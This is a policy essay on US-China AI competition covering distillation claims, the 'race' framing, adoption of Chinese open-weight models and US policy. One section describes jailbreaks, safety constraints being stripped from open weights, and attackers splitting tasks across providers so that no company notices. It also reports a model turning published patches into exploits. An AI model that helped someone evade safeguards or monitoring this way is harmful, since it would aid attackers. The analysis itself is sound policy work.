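### Copying or innovation?

American AI companies offer distillation as another explanation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that distillation is a legitimate method, which companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but that these three had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

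In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. China's commerce ministry had responded to such charges in July by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

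The fullest outside investigation is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

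Chan takes the second view. He wants the government to help American labs stop large-scale distillation, but he argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. After K3, he added that a gap this narrow is hard to explain by distillation alone.

The amounts of data give him some support. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion, about 1% of V3's training data. That is far too little to build a model from, but the later stages of training need much less data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, so even 150,000 good examples from a stronger model could noticeably improve a model's reasoning or programming.

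Chan's point about the narrow gap is weaker, because a lab that trained on the outputs of each new American model would also stay a few months behind. The legal and policy journal Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Chan would not dispute that, but the two disagree about how much of the progress would remain without the copying.

One way to test whether Chinese labs depend on distillation is to see what happens when it becomes harder. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes something close to this. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese labs went more than two months without a major release, and some people concluded that they had depended on distillation all along. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which She Zongming considers a clear counterexample. But K3.1 Pro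 is K3 with further training, as *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains. Distilled examples help most at this stage, and Moonshot could have collected them before the defences improved. A strong new base model, trained after a long period without access, would be much better evidence that Chinese labs don't depend on distillation.

Independent researchers could also repeat a published method using data that contains no American model's outputs. If the result is as good, the method explains the model's performance. Other labs' attempts to reproduce R1's training suggested that this was true of R1. Sparse attention is an easier case, because Claude's answers don't reveal how to make a model cheaper to run. The training data would be the most direct evidence, but open-weight developers usually publish only the finished parameters.

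### The dispute over the word "race"

Hass objects to the word "race" because it suggests that the United States can control how fast China advances. He also thinks the term serves particular interests, and says Sam Altman uses it to argue for whatever incentive or regulatory exemption OpenAI wants at the time. Hass warns that if both governments believe they are in a race, each will treat everything the other does as a threat.

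Kim and Turner Lee also use the word "race" in the same Brookings collection, but neither draws the conclusions Hass fears. Kim worries mainly about terrorists and rogue states, and she wants Washington and Beijing to act in parallel to keep dangerous AI away from them. Turner Lee wants the United States to win by restoring research funding and welcoming foreign students. She criticises the Trump administration for cutting the National Science Foundation's computer science funding by 31%. Hass could accept most of both proposals, so the three disagree less than their choice of words suggests.

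In the June 2026 Brookings podcast, Hass asked Chan and Edelman whether "race" was the right description, and both said no. Chan said it "flattens everything", because American labs are chasing AGI while Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman agreed that American politicians use the idea mostly to justify policies after the fact, but thought racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China". That fits poorly with Chan's view that China has other goals.

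They also differed on who would lead in innovation. Edelman bet on the United States because of its talent and investment, though he thought it might be slower to put AI to use. Chan agreed about software but expected China to lead in robots and other physical AI. Edelman said the size of the American lead depended on whom you asked: "Three months, six months, 18 months." He cared more about which country would spread AI through its economy.

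Five weeks later, in his explainer on K3, Chan himself spoke of an AI race between the two countries, "a contest between nations over global power and influence", though he still maintained that having the best model is only part of it. In the podcast, he had already described something like a race in a few narrow areas, above all cyber capabilities. He wanted the United States to stay ahead in these because he thought it would be dangerous if China had a Mythos-level model first and could try it on American defences.

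### If a few months are enough

Hass's forecast of a small gap has held up well. His claim that neither country will gain a decisive edge also depends on an assumption he doesn't defend, that a lead of a few months is not worth much.

In cybersecurity, a lead of a few months already matters. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could study repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If an attacker had the five-month lead instead, the damage could be severe, but the attacker's country would not gain a permanent advantage in AI.

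A permanent advantage is more plausible if AI systems take over much of AI research. Progress would then accelerate, and the same lag would mean a much larger difference in ability. At ten index points a month instead of two, a four-month lag would be 40 points instead of 8. It would be misleading to call the two countries evenly matched, even though the lag in months had not changed.

Compute would also matter more, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers at once. China is short of compute. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand overwhelmed its computing capacity. If American labs kept their best models to themselves, Chinese labs could not distil them.

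Under those conditions, Hass would be wrong that neither side can gain a decisive edge. His objection to the race framing would still have force, since wanting a decisive lead does not give Washington the means to hold China back. His warning about mutual suspicion would become more urgent, because a government that expected to fall behind permanently would have a strong reason to act before that happened.

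## Open-weight models and what Washington should do at home

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, even commercially. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, that DeepSeek had attached tighter terms to V3 a month earlier, limiting redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In the mid-2025 Brookings collection, Tabassi credits R1 with starting a wider move to open models among China's large technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's strongest defenders of closed models.

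### Why give a model away?

Tabassi distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most Chinese releases are only open-weight, so outsiders can't check what the models learned from.

As Chan described the commercial strategy for Brookings in March 2026, a company gives its model away, lets developers build software around it, and then charges for integration and support. This suits Alibaba best because it is China's largest cloud provider and can rent out the servers on which customers run its Qwen models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Singapore's national AI programme may have steered business from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud by choosing Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. DeepSeek has no cloud of its own and has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies instead.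 Giving models away also gains a young company a reputation, which helps it recruit and raise money.

Tabassi sees a longer-term benefit for China as a country. Organisations that build a model into their infrastructure may come to depend on its supplier, which would give China lasting influence. But DeepSeek can't switch off a downloaded copy of R1 or raise its price, whereas OpenAI can do both with a closed model. The dependence therefore has to come from upgrades and from the services around the model. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. A customer there relies on Huawei for the servers too, while a company that runs the same model on its own machines needs China only for upgrades.

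### Downloads and derivatives

The usual evidence of adoption comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. That September, Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama to become the most downloaded model family.

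Hugging Face's own report in August 2026 showed Qwen much further ahead. The figures are in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

| Period | Chinese models | Downloads | American models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total to September 2025 | Qwen | 325 million | Llama | 324 million |
| Total to March 2026 | Qwen | 942 million | Llama | 476 million |
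| Total to March 2026 | All tracked | 1.15 billion | All tracked | 723 million |
| 2026, as reported in August | Qwen | 2.05 billion | Google | 418 million |
| 2026, as reported in August | Qwen | 2.05 billion | Meta | 227 million |

The last two rows come from a different count, so they can't be subtracted from the others. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads, including those on other platforms such as its own ModelScope. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says Qwen reached this number in six months, while CCPIT calls it a cumulative total.

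Developers also publish derivatives, which are models adapted from someone else's, usually by further training. Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. By August Qwen had 151,448, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, according to the Hugging Face report as quoted by Constellation Research.

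Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Small models make up most of the total. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B did exceptionally well and DeepSeek's V3.2 did badly.

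*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, from August 2026, offers a better check because it examines which models researchers used in published papers. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Qwen accounted for half of all open-weight choices, and Chinese models together for 60.5%. So Qwen's lead among researchers is real, but the public still mostly uses American products. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of visits to language-model websites in August 2025.

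### What American companies pay for

Luong also cites a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. One investor's impression is weak evidence, but by late 2026 several American companies' use of Chinese models was well documented. Lindy, a 25-person company in San Francisco, had been paying more for Anthropic's Claude than for its entire staff. In June it switched to DeepSeek-V4 and reported that its costs for running models fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, as Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction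 among US businesses*.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey in September 2026 of 400 Americans who decide on their companies' AI spending. These companies spent 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese models. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) lists the shares as 61% for Moonshot's Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Z.ai's GLM and only 3% for Qwen, the leader in downloads. Llama had 7%.

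But open models made up 4% of the companies' total spending on models, so the Chinese share of that spending was about 3.6%. Much of this is due to price, since open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70. At those prices, a company that used open models for 19% of its tokens would spend about 4% of its model budget on them.

In his July 2026 explainer, Chan said that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and that this was starting to challenge the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic. The survey shows little sign of that yet, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of companies' AI spending in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. The second half of the Chinese strategy, in which free models lead to paid services, is also unproven. An American company can pay another American company to run a Chinese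 model, in which case Moonshot or DeepSeek may earn nothing.

### Removable safeguards

Tabassi's main worry about open-weight models is that anyone can remove their safety constraints, for example to automate cyberattacks. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can't refuse a request or close an account, which the company behind a closed model can do.

Kim worries about terrorists and rogue states, which may have little to lose and so are hard to deter. AI is much easier to obtain and harder to monitor than a nuclear weapon, which requires enriched uranium and a large industrial effort. Open-weight models, which she doesn't mention, are the clearest case of what she describes. They also weaken some of her remedies, which include export controls and monitoring, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

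Chan raised a third risk in his April 2026 testimony, published by Brookings. He cited a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, that Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than American ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. Meinhardt and colleagues report that CAISI found DeepSeek's models to be on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American ones. Chan also warned that an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice the pattern.

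Chan wants Washington to offer grants, subsidised compute or other incentives to American developers of strong open models. He argues that without these incentives, the United States leaves China an important route to worldwide adoption. He doesn't explain how an American open model would avoid the problem Tabassi raises, since users could remove its safeguards just as easily.

Considering who uses the model partly reconciles the two positions. A company that installs a customer-service assistant will leave the safeguards in place and wants them to be hard to trick. An American open model would probably serve it better than a Chinese one, and would not come with Chinese political censorship. A terrorist would remove the safeguards, so only the capability of the best available open model matters in that case. An American model would add little to the danger from terrorists if it were no stronger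 than the best Chinese one, which they can already download, but a much stronger model could add a great deal.

Washington could therefore subsidise open models only up to the level that Chinese labs have already released, after testing each one for dangerous abilities. This limit would barely hinder Chan's goal of wide adoption, because Qwen has shown that a model can be widely adopted without being the best. The drawback is that Chinese labs would set the limit, and GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks, has already raised it a long way. Chan's proposal for common safety protocols with China would address this problem more directly, though he expects it to be an "uphill battle".

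Subsidies would also help Chinese competitors, who can build on American open models. Luong reports that Meta planned to keep its next major model closed, partly because it feared that DeepSeek and others had used Llama to catch up. By August 2026, however, Meta had released another open model, and so had Nvidia.

### Start-ups or national champions?

In Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech* (2025), Wheeler predicted that large American companies would use DeepSeek's R1 to argue for less oversight and more consolidation. He thought it proved the opposite, because China had subsidised Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as its national champions, but the breakthrough came from a hedge fund's offshoot. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic had been start-ups too. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, but its management held it back. One theory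 is that the chatbot threatened the search business.

He therefore asked for firm antitrust enforcement, and for tax policies and easier stock-market listings so that founders would not have to sell to a dominant company. He also wanted safety standards backed by audits at least as strict as those for the financial system.

His prediction was right. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited R1 as a reason for deregulation. Wheeler's account of DeepSeek is more open to dispute. Scanlon (2025), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues in *Beyond DeepSeek* (not the Stanford brief of the same title) that the company was a product of state-backed innovation. Scanlon points out that by December 2023 DeepSeek had "national high-tech enterprise" status, which brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and research grants. Its home province, Zhejiang, was also among at least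 17 provinces that promised AI companies vouchers for computing power.

These vouchers were worth up to about $300,000 per company, or 5% of the cost of V3's training run, and Scanlon doesn't show that DeepSeek received one. She also mentions a trillion-yuan programme from the Bank of China, but the bank announced it three days after R1 came out. Her strongest evidence of official favour is an invitation for Liang to advise Premier Li Qiang, which she dates to early 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues place it after V3's release in December 2024, which would make it a response to DeepSeek's success. They conclude that DeepSeek had "limited — if any — direct state support", although it did benefit from engineers whose education the state had paid for. Wheeler was therefore largely right about direct support.

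Alibaba is a bigger problem for his argument, because it is one of the champions he contrasted with DeepSeek and it now has the world's most downloaded open models. American companies spend far more on models from Moonshot and DeepSeek, both start-ups, than on Alibaba's, which he could cite in reply. But Alibaba and Tencent helped fund Moonshot, much as Microsoft funded OpenAI, and Amazon and Google funded Anthropic. Start-ups do make breakthroughs, but often with a large company's money, so an antitrust policy that blocked such investments could leave them with less computing power.

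The courts also gave Wheeler less than he hoped for from the cases he cited. In April 2025 a federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. In September the judge in the earlier search case ordered Google to share some data with competitors but didn't make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In November a third judge ruled that Meta held no illegal monopoly, since it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. All three were trial-court decisions and open to appeal. The search ruling partly supports Wheeler, because start-ups had challenged Google as he said they would, but their success also weakened the case for breaking it up.

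### Four programmes and the AI Action Plan

Besides more research funding, Turner Lee wants the government to rebuild its partnerships with universities and industry. She also objects to how it treats foreign students. In April 2025 the administration suddenly revoked 1,800 student visas and then reinstated them, and it later promised to "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Meanwhile, Chinese universities are recruiting the researchers these policies deter.

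Chan proposes the most detailed programme. Besides open models, he names energy and research computing as gaps. He cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 9% of national demand and more than twice the 2024 amount. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chan wants faster permits and grid connections, and more transformers and transmission equipment. He would also give university researchers large-scale compute, because companies now publish less of their best work and have little reason to fund research without a quick return.

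Villasenor calls for investment and an "innovation-friendly" climate in a single sentence at the end of his January 2025 Brookings article, and he doesn't say which rules he would drop. Wheeler's mandatory audits would be hard to fit into such a climate if it means few obligations for developers. If it means only clear and flexible rules, the two could agree, since Wheeler also opposes "crushing regulation".

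The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Chan didn't set out his programme until 2026, so the plan's overlap with his ideas doesn't mean he influenced it.

| Proposal | Author | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open models | Chan | Yes |
| Faster permits and more energy | Chan | Yes |
| Compute for researchers | Chan | Yes, through a national research resource |
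| More research funding | Turner Lee | New tasks for the National Science Foundation, despite budget cuts |
| Openness to foreign students | Turner Lee | No |
| Lighter regulation | Villasenor | Yes |
| Competition policy | Wheeler | No |
| Enforceable safety rules | Wheeler | No, although it calls for security evaluations |

Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* collects its scholars' reactions. Niam Yaraghi welcomed the support for open models and thought the plan could speed up medical research. Mark Muro liked its coverage of energy and data centres but called the lack of anything on attracting foreign students "a huge gap". Wheeler argued that without a competition policy the plan would mainly enrich already dominant companies.

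The most damaging criticism was that the government might not be able to carry out the plan. Raj Korpan noted that the plan relies on the National Science Foundation to run new AI laboratories and expand researchers' access to computing, but the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's grants. Stephanie Pell doubted that federal agencies, having purged so many staff, could recruit the experts they needed to evaluate models.

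Cameron Kerry questioned the plan's export programme, which promotes American chips, data systems, models and applications as a complete package. Many governments want to keep control of their own AI systems, and Kerry expected that an all-or-nothing offer would increase their fear of depending on the United States. Chinese open-weight models make that offer harder to sell, because a government can download Qwen for free and run it on servers it already owns.
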